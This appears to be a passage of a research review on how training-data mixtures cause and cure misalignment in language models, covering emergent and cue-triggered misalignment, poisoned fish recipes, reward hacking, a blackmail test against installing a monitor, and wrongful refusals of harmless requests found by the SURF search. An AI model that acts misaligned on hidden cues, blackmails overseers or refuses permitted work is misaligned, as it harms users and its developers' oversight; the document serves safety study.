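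The added examples made up about 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, yet they reduced misalignment more than the 25 per cent of secure code in the earlier experiment, which was mixed in from the start and left the model mildly misaligned. Their position at the end of fine-tuning mattered more than their share of the data. The recovery was incomplete, since the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

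### Text about AI in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that already has dispositions from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested where some of these dispositions come from. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. One model received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

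Each test question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues had written documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and kept another 1,503 questions separate. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Separate questions |
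|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% more about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% more about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 per cent of text about good behaviour worked much better than filtering, which removed over 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The good examples often described an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few examples of an AI system facing such a choice. Extra text about bad behaviour had only a small effect on the related questions and none on the separate ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so much of it that more adds little. Tice and colleagues tried only one amount of each kind of artificial text, so how the effects vary between 0 and 1 per cent is unknown.

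The models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra text about good AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. The model with extra text about bad AI had been more misaligned than the one with ordinary text before this tuning, but was less misaligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

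The good examples also worked when added late. Adding about 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 per cent of training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 per cent for adding about ten times as many throughout. The models with good examples averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven capability tests, though with only one training run of each kind, it is hard to know how much of that loss was chance. The misalignment tests measured which of two actions a fairly weak model selected, which may differ from what a capable model would do when it can act. The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

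### Preference tuning and existing behaviour

In preference tuning, more data from a source does not reliably give the model more of what that source teaches. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned Olmo 3, adding preference pairs did not steadily improve the model, and adding prompts from one domain did not consistently improve results in that domain. These results concern benchmark scores, not character. One possible reason is that the model learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair. Two answers to a maths question may differ mainly in tone or length, so the subject of the prompt is a poor guide to what the model learns.

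A model can also learn to rank the pairs without changing what it writes. Menezes and colleagues preference-tuned a model on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. During training, the model came to favour the refusal in nearly every pair, but when it wrote its own responses, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. They attribute this to the first word or so of a free response, where the model was still more likely to comply than refuse. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals did change the behaviour.

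Preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning may change a model differently internally. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to become more or less sycophantic and more or less prone to repeating itself. For each behaviour, they identified a small set of internal directions along which the model's activity varied when the behaviour occurred. On a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), the average overlap between the directions before and after training was 0.939 for preference tuning and 0.745 for supervised fine-tuning. The "reweighting" in the title refers to changes in how the model uses these directions, not to the weights of data sources.

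Preference tuning therefore seems mostly to strengthen or weaken existing behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning also changes the structure behind it. But the overlap figures show only where that structure lies, and the experiment did not establish what caused the rest of the change in behaviour. The experiment also used the same kind of data throughout and did not vary its share.

Separate evidence suggests that emergent misalignment amplifies something already in the model. OpenAI's researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They also produced emergent misalignment in another model through reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. A single number carries too little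 information to describe a malicious character, so the model had probably learned most of that character earlier. If so, a fine-tuning source can increase a behaviour that none of its examples contain, as long as the model learned it in pretraining.

### Gradual and sudden changes

Behaviour that a source demonstrates directly tends to change gradually with that source's share. In Google DeepMind's experiment, confusion about the date rose smoothly as Gemini wrote more of the responses. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern in code quality. Judges rated 49 per cent of answers as poor or dangerous when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure. That figure fell to 29 per cent when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure, 10 per cent at 50 per cent, 5 per cent at 25 per cent and 3 per cent at 10 per cent. When behaviour changes this gradually, a developer who has measured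 it at two nearby shares can make a reasonable guess about a share between them.

Emergent misalignment looks more sudden, but a steady internal change could produce the same pattern. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers is Φ(−3 + 4s), where s is the share of bad examples and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The quantity in brackets rises steadily with s, but the rate is 0.1 per cent with no bad examples, 0.3 per cent at a share of 5 per cent, 2 per cent at 25, 16 per cent at 50 and 50 per cent at 75. At a share of 5 per cent, a sample of 44 answers would contain no misaligned ones about nine times in ten.

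Nobody has fitted this formula to the experiments, but one measurement is consistent with it. The feature linked to dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A model trained on a small share of bad examples may therefore be closer to misalignment than its score suggests, and internal measurements could give developers earlier warning.

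The formula above only rises, so a steady internal change cannot explain a behaviour that reverses direction. More BeaverTails examples made models less safe, and in DeepMind's experiment blackmail seemed to become more common when Gemini wrote fewer of the responses. Some reversals may be noise from small tests or single training runs. Others could arise because a source contains examples that teach opposite lessons, or because the effect of later training depends on what the model learned first. For these behaviours, results at two shares are a poor guide to results at the shares between them, so the developer has to train and test a model at the share they intend to use.

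## Behaviour attached to the wrong cues

A developer can test a model trained with exactly the share of a source they intend to use and still miss a problem, because the model may behave badly only on prompts unlike those in the test. Training on a source teaches a model both how to respond and when to respond that way. Developers rarely specify when, so the model picks it up from whatever the source's prompts have in common, which could be their subject but also their vocabulary, layout or length.

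*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies these accidental lessons. The chunks are the separate datasets that developers combine for training after pretraining, each meant to teach one thing, such as coding or refusal. It is possible that nobody checks what the combination teaches. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The model could evidently add, but something about the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

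### How a source's weight affects a cue

Murray and colleagues traced several such habits in Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca.

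A simple formula shows how weights come into this. Let wᵢ be the weight of source i, fᵢ the fraction of its examples whose prompts contain some cue, and bᵢ the fraction of those examples that show the behaviour. If a model relied on this cue alone and reproduced the frequencies in its training data, its chance of showing the behaviour when the cue appears would be

(w₁f₁b₁ + … + wₖfₖbₖ) / (w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ)

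Suppose that each use of "elucidate" is a separate prompt, that all of CodeAlpaca's answers contain code, and that no answers from the other sources do. The word would then produce code 85 per cent of the time. Doubling CodeAlpaca's weight relative to the other sources would raise that figure to 92 per cent, and halving the weight would lower it to 74 per cent. Adding 1,400 ordinary questions that use the word, and whose answers contain no code, would bring the figure down to 50 per cent.

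If a cue appears in only one source, that source's weight cancels out, so the chance is the same whether the source supplies 1 per cent of the data or 90 per cent. A real model responds to many cues at once and needs enough examples to learn any of them, so weight still matters, especially when it is very small. But cutting the weight may do little to weaken the model's response to a cue that no other source contradicts.

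One of Tülu 3's stock phrases fits the formula fairly well. The model tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", and 93 per cent of the answers to such problems in its training data include the phrase. Murray and colleagues varied the numbers of training examples with and without the phrase, and the trained models used it more or less often accordingly. Models trained without the phrase never produced it.

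### Finding the failures with SURF

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) searches for prompts that trigger a behaviour in the wrong situation. The user describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a correct statement. SURF needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models whose parameters and data are private.

The search uses attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract them from Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts. In each round, the program typically draws 360 sets of up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt to fit each set. The model under test responds to each prompt, and a judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.

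The program saves the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds. In the next round, its chance of drawing an attribute is proportional to the total score of the saved prompts that have it. If financial vocabulary occurs in saved prompts that scored 90 and 80, and Dutch occurs in one that scored 60, the program is nearly three times as likely to draw financial vocabulary as Dutch. A search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds. Because different searches settle on different attributes, the team typically ran 15 in parallel.

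Murray and colleagues searched seven models for up to five kinds of failure and kept 75 prompts from each search. All 75 prompts for GPT-5.1 produced wrongful refusals, but only 1 per cent of those for Claude Opus 4.5 did. Wrongful contradictions occurred on 52 per cent of the prompts for Haiku 4.5 and 85 per cent of those for Tülu 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for PHP code, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. These percentages measure how well the search succeeded, not how often ordinary users would run into the failures.

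The failures usually persisted when the prompts were reworded, though. The team reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to every version. In most of the searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. But some tiny edits eliminated the failure. In 20 attempts each, Haiku 4.5 always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?", so a test that used only one of the last two wordings would have missed the problem.

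### Linking a failure to its data with TURF

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) traces a bad response back to the training data, so it needs access to that data. First, a language model lists ten attributes of each training prompt and ten of each training response. TURF then converts each attribute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups by similarity.

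To explain a failure, a language model first lists ten attributes of the bad response without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which has a description of the failure, picks the three attributes most responsible. Murray and colleagues split the task because a single judge tended to restate the description, with attributes such as "didn't follow instructions". For each chosen attribute, the program finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts which groups the matching prompts fall into. The likely cue is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

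For Tülu 3's unneeded code, that attribute was highly formal and elaborate vocabulary, which had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The count does not adjust for how common an attribute is across the whole dataset, so a very common one could score highly without causing the behaviour. TURF therefore identifies a possible cause, which the developer has to confirm by changing the data and retraining.

Very small groups of examples can create a habit. Tülu 3 sometimes attributed other companies' models to the Allen Institute, though only 220 of its 940,000 fine-tuning prompts, or about one in 4,300, teach it about its own identity. Going by the formula, these were probably enough because hardly any other prompts ask who made an AI model, so almost nothing in the data teaches a different answer. After several examples in which it declined to give technical details of the iPhone 13, Tülu 3 also refused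 a range of harmless questions about the phone.

Accidental cues can also distort benchmark scores. NuminaMath, a maths dataset, supplied 6.8 per cent of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture. About 23 per cent of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent of prompts in the other maths sets. In addition, 65 per cent of NuminaMath's answers use a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool, but it can write out a call to it and make up the result. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, mentions of the tool rose by 50 per cent and accuracy fell. Tülu 3 behaved this way even after reinforcement learning on maths.

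In another test, researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, whose answers are only a word or so long. Tülu 3's responses became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on that data, hardly changed. A developer who saw only the lower score might have added more logic data, although the model's reasoning ability was not the problem.

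### Removing examples or balancing them

Murray and colleagues tested cause and effect most directly on Tülu 3's tendency to reject true facts. The model's training data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches it to push back on users' mistaken assumptions. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers reject the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

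The team trained models on varying numbers of these rejections and of correct answers to similar questions about true inventions. Removing rejections and adding correct answers each reduced the error. All the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so neither remedy removed the intended behaviour.

Removing the rest of CoCoNot from the mixture also lowered the background rate of wrongful rejections. The habit therefore came partly from 250 examples with a distinctive format and partly from the larger remainder of the dataset, which taught contradiction in general. Lowering CoCoNot's weight would weaken both influences, but also any useful scepticism the dataset teaches. Adding correct answers in the same format targets the false association more precisely.

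These experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning. Murray and colleagues did not rerun the later stages on the altered data, but they measured several cues in the released versions of Tülu 3. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some cues and weakened others, in ways the team could not predict, and generally did not remove them. The cues also persisted in the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The study tested only single exchanges, which may overstate some failures. Putting other exchanges before the question reduced wrongful rejections, even when those exchanges were rejections. Claude models also failed much less often when given Anthropic's published system prompts.

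The amount of misleading data is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained 162 models on data in which an irrelevant feature, such as the presence of a date, went with correct answers in either 10 or 90 per cent of cases. Accuracy was often lower at 90 per cent, but in some maths tests it was the same or slightly higher. They measured only task accuracy, so the effect on a model's dispositions could be different.

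### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The same mechanism can hide much more serious behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat that ranged from 0 to 100 per cent code. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each from at least three separately trained models for each share of code. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the code data.

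GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time at every share of insecure code in the data up to 90 per cent. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time at a 20 per cent share and 25.0 per cent at a 90 per cent share. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1 per cent on ordinary questions but reached 31.2 and 43.3 per cent with the coding prompt. Some misalignment appeared with the coding prompt even when insecure code made up 5 per cent of the data.

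Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. When the cue was present, the misbehaviour extended beyond code and was as varied as ordinary emergent misalignment, which can include harmful advice and extreme political views. Other coding cues also triggered it, and even a note that the user was a professional Python programmer made it somewhat more frequent.

GPT-4o's results differed little between 20 and 90 per cent, which is close to what the formula predicts. Only the insecure code had coding prompts, so a larger share of chat gave the model no examples of good behaviour in a coding context. GPT-4.1's results varied more with the share, as they would if the model learned the cue more thoroughly from more examples.

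The averages hide large differences between questions. When the cue was present, GPT-4o's misalignment on some questions, including one that offered the model a single wish, peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. On others it appeared abruptly above a threshold. To check whether chance explained the pattern, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A developer who relied on one or two questions could therefore conclude that adding insecure code had made the model safer.

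#### The fish-recipe test

Chat and code look very different, so the team also built a dataset in which the good and bad examples were all recipes. In different versions, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were for fish or seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The evaluation paired each ordinary question with a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

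After training with 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. So the cue can be a subject as well as a format, and it need not relate to recipes.

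Dubiński and colleagues state that questions without a cue produced no misaligned answers at any share of poisonous recipes, but their detailed results for GPT-4.1 show some even at 10 per cent. Misaligned answers to these questions became more common as the share grew.

#### Benign training afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the coding prompt 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt, so the later training had not completely erased the behaviour.

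Still, 0.41 per cent is only about ten answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions, and is less than a fiftieth of the rate for the model trained on a 20 per cent mixture. The code dataset has 6,000 examples, so insecure code made up about 38 per cent of the two stages combined. Training on chat last evidently lowered the rate far more than mixing it in, even though the chat data contained no coding prompts. The formula cannot explain this because it does not include the order of training.

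That result supports OpenAI's finding of quick recovery after about 200 harmless examples, but recovery can look more complete than it is when measured on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which safety training on chat removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks.

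#### Labelling the bad examples

Another approach, called inoculation prompting, leaves the bad data in place and adds a prompt that requests the bad behaviour. The model can then link the behaviour to the request instead of adopting it generally. This often worked on ordinary questions, but the added prompt itself became a cue for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers with a prompt that asked for them. When given the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and about 12 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

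In a different experiment, models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected persona sometimes adopted it when given the opposite instruction. In another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment under the original prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and reasoning.

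### Why some studies found visible harm

Other researchers have reported harm on ordinary tests when only 10 to 25 per cent of the data was bad. The data mixed with the bad examples is one likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed insecure code with secure code, and wrong advice with correct advice on the same subject. Nothing in the prompts distinguished good examples from bad, so the model could not learn to show the bad behaviour only after a cue. Wang's team saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions at 75 per cent insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none in GPT-4o at 90 per cent when the rest was chat.

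This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two teams also used different questions and scoring rules. It also doesn't fit the code results of Ouyang and colleagues, who mixed in correct code and still saw no misalignment. They warn about data that is 10 to 25 per cent incorrect, but in their own results section they describe the effect of that amount as insignificant.

The studies also counted different things as harm. At some proportions of bad training data, a model can give worse answers on the training topic, or comply with harmful requests like those in the data, while its answers on unrelated subjects show no detectable harm.

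Equal amounts of bad data can also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5 per cent of a set of bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced a rate of 20 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened its effect in the one model tested. This may be because no single topic then distinguishes the bad examples from the rest. Misalignment rates also depend on the model and the training settings, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, so no share of bad data can serve as a general safety limit.

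### What dilution achieves

Diluting the bad data with benign data often eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions and made it less frequent when a cue was present. Dilution can therefore still be worthwhile if developers know that ordinary tests may miss any remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues do not argue against it, but they worry that a developer who does not know which data was bad is unlikely to guess the cue. They suggest testing models in a much wider range of contexts or using a search tool such as SURF, though neither is certain to find an unknown cue.

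In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) measured how much adding safety data reduced misalignment and how much remained. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, and separately on 600 such examples mixed with 5,400 ordinary chats. The added safety data equalled 20 per cent of the original training set. Their cue was one sentence about the user's situation, in the same field as the bad advice, placed before an unrelated question. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with the cue.

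| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Bad advice, general safety data added | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Bad advice, safety data with context added | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Diluted bad advice | 11.5 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| Diluted, general safety data added | 7.5 | 13.9 | 18.3 |
| Diluted, safety data with context added | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

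When the cue was present, dilution cut the rate of misalignment by 71 to 82 per cent. Without the cue, the rate fell from 34–38 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the diluted set contained only a ninth as many bad examples, so part of the improvement must come from having less bad data.

The rows with context show the effect of Mai and Kaczér's own method. They replaced half of the safety examples with copies of the other half and added a sentence of context from the fine-tuning prompts to each copy, leaving the good answers unchanged. This gave the model examples of good behaviour with the cue present, which general safety data lacks. Copies without a context sentence did not help, so the improvement came from the contrast between each example and its copy, not from repetition. Context sentences from everyday chats produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

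The method does not remove the narrow behaviour. The models trained mostly on bad advice still gave misaligned answers more than 90 per cent of the time when asked for advice in the training field. A developer who wants to stop the bad advice has to correct or remove the training examples that contain it. Mai and Kaczér tested only one small model and one amount of safety data, and they warn that a low rate of misaligned answers with their cues does not rule out other cues that trigger such answers.

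A training mixture can cause similar problems even if it contains no bad examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of choosing by sex in settings where that is normal, such as animal breeding. On questions about fairness between people, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. Training on advice to keep or share research data had a similar effect on questions about users' privacy. Scores on general alignment tests changed little.

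In the privacy experiment, Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the number of original training examples, but this did not reliably fix the problem. Good examples from the affected field reduced it substantially. The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training prompts, which made the confusion more likely. Rewording the questions made it less frequent but did not eliminate it.

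Dilution can also fail altogether. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) saw no benefit from dilution when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by ending a program before its tests run. They hoped the documents would stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned if it later learned to cheat. The model expressed approval of reward hacking, but it also became more misaligned before any further training.

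They then raised the share of ordinary documents in the mixture from 50 to 90 and 99 per cent, keeping the total amount of training roughly the same. Misalignment rose slightly, even though the number of artificial documents fell from about 56,000 in the least diluted mixture to about 1,500 in the most diluted. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that a different set of documents about reward hacking caused no initial misalignment at 99 per cent dilution, so the outcome seems to depend on what the documents teach.

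Nearly all of the increase in misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiment came from one test, in which a model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. At 50 per cent dilution, the misalignment rate on that test rose from about 0 to 90 per cent. Without that test, the average misalignment score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jose and Stastny do not know why the rate rose so much on that test, and they note that critics consider such scenarios unrealistic. They also used only one base model, so the result is stronger evidence that dilution can fail than that it usually fails.

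## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its data and correcting it

Dilution leaves the bad examples in the mixture. A developer who knew which examples had caused a behaviour could remove or correct them. Developers can look for these examples with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without each example in turn and measure the difference. For a dataset of 378,000 examples, that would take 378,000 training runs, so practical methods score all the examples with an estimate that needs less computation. The developer then changes the highest-scoring examples and retrains once to see whether the behaviour has changed.

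### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from derivatives taken at the end of a single run. Suppose training has found parameters θ* where the total loss is as low as possible. At that point the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If the developer now raises the weight of example m by a small amount ε, its gradient gₘ is no longer fully cancelled, and the parameters shift until the gradients balance again. Let H again be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The new balance requires HΔθ + εgₘ = 0, so the parameters move by

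Δθ = −εH⁻¹gₘ

Let b again be the gradient of the behaviour's score. The change in the score per unit of added weight is then

influence of example m = −bᵀH⁻¹gₘ

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses this form. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, which changes the score by about the negative of the example's influence.

The matrix H accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place. If two examples push equally hard on different parameters, and the loss curves 100 times more sharply along one parameter than along the other, the example that pushes on the flatter one moves it 100 times as far. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 49 quintillion entries. A method called EK-FAC approximates it with much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. Gradient similarity is cheaper still. It ignores H and measures only how closely the direction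 of training on an example matches the direction that strengthens the behaviour:

similarity = −b·gₘ / (‖b‖ ‖gₘ‖)

Both methods need a gradient for the behaviour. For emergent misalignment, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a judge model score them. It subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, then weighted the answers' gradients by the results. The subtraction cancels whatever good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English. With this gradient, EK-FAC picked out influential examples only slightly better than gradient similarity did.

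Using gradients no longer has to require a prohibitive amount of computation. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 fine-tuning examples of Tülu 3 in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They used a small model (0.6 billion parameters), computed gradients for only its last four layers, and stored 64 numbers per component instead of 1,024.

The formula is exact only for tiny changes in the weights of training examples, at a true minimum of the loss, but developers use it to decide whether to delete a tenth or a quarter of a dataset. It also doesn't account for whether the remaining examples would produce the same behaviour anyway.

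### Activations, probes and judges

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Comparing activations needs no gradients for the training examples, which makes it much cheaper. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which first appeared in February 2026 as *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, applies this idea to preference tuning. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri took prompts to which a model responded differently before and after the tuning. Let h(r) be the average activations for response r, always computed with the model from before the tuning. The change in behaviour, averaged over K prompts, is

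v = (1/K) Σ [h(response after tuning) − h(response before tuning)]

For each preference pair i in the training data, the corresponding difference is

dᵢ = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response)

and the pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them, v·dᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖). A score near 1 means that the preferred response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new behaviour differs from the old.

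Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses to compare, so in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee compared each example's activations before and after training. They scored the example by how closely this shift matched the average shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates activations for responses with the behaviour from those for responses without it. The probe's score for example x is w·(h(x) − μ), where w is the direction the probe learned, scaled to length 1, h(x) is the example's activation, and μ is the average activation over the training data.

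*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) partly justifies using probes to find influential training examples, even though probes do not estimate the effect of training. It replaces the test examples in an influence function with an internal direction that represents a concept, and shows that simple probe scores are a first-order approximation of the result. In the paper's tests, the probes performed comparably and ran more than ten times faster.

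The remaining method is to have a language model read each example and rate how likely it is to teach the behaviour. This judge doesn't need access to the trained model's parameters, but it has to guess from the text what another model will learn. TURF also relies on a language model's descriptions of the data.

Goodfire's costs for 378,000 preference pairs were about $30 for activation scores, $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge. The $30 excludes the work of finding suitable prompts. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 harmful requests, each with and without a formatting instruction, and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each of two versions of the model. A judge scored all 3.2 million responses, and they used the scores to select 150 prompts. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge method didn't need them.

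### Harmful compliance in Olmo 2

Goodfire studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. During preference tuning, Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, became more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only when the request included an instruction about length or format. For example, the seven-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor both before and after preference tuning. When the request also set a limit of 50 words, the model still refused every time before preference tuning but complied in 95 per cent of attempts afterwards.

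Xiao and Aranguri first checked that their vector v represented this behaviour. When they added it to the activations of the earlier version, the model complied more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with those that did not. They then ranked the preference pairs by similarity to v, removed the top 30,000 (about 8 per cent), and repeated the preference tuning from the same checkpoint. On 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63 per cent. Removing 30,000 pairs using the judge's ranking or the gradient ranking reduced the rate by less, though both rankings did better than the activation scores when the team removed the fewest pairs.

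In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected response refused. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing the pairs, reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent. The labels came from GPT-4o, which graded responses from several models against a rubric. GPT-4o may have given too much credit for following the formatting instruction, but Goodfire did not test this.

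Twenty language models had written the responses, so the data could also be grouped by model. Dropping every pair that included a response from any of the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84 per cent without lowering maths scores. This correction is the closest to reweighting, since it sets the weight of a few sources to zero. But it probably removed much more data than the others did. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37 per cent of the pairs would have included a response from at least one of the four. Each ranking method also picked a different four models, and the best choice came from a variant that compared each pair with the 150 prompts one at a time instead of with their average.

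### Broad habits in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with more ordinary habits. They started from the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the original fine-tuning data, and selected seven behaviours that seemed to become more common:

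- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10 per cent and then the top 25 per cent, and retrained from the same checkpoint. They compared these models with models retrained after the same number of random deletions. Only refusal clearly fell more with targeted removal than with random removal. About 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so removing 10 per cent could have removed them all, but the retrained model used such phrases as much as before.

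One probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other behaviour too. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would have counted the probe as a success.

The methods were not simply broken. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. This mixture produced emergent misalignment, and they used each ranking to choose which half of the data to remove.

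| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Bad examples differ in how much harm they do, so a filter's accuracy at spotting them does not fully predict how much it will reduce misalignment.

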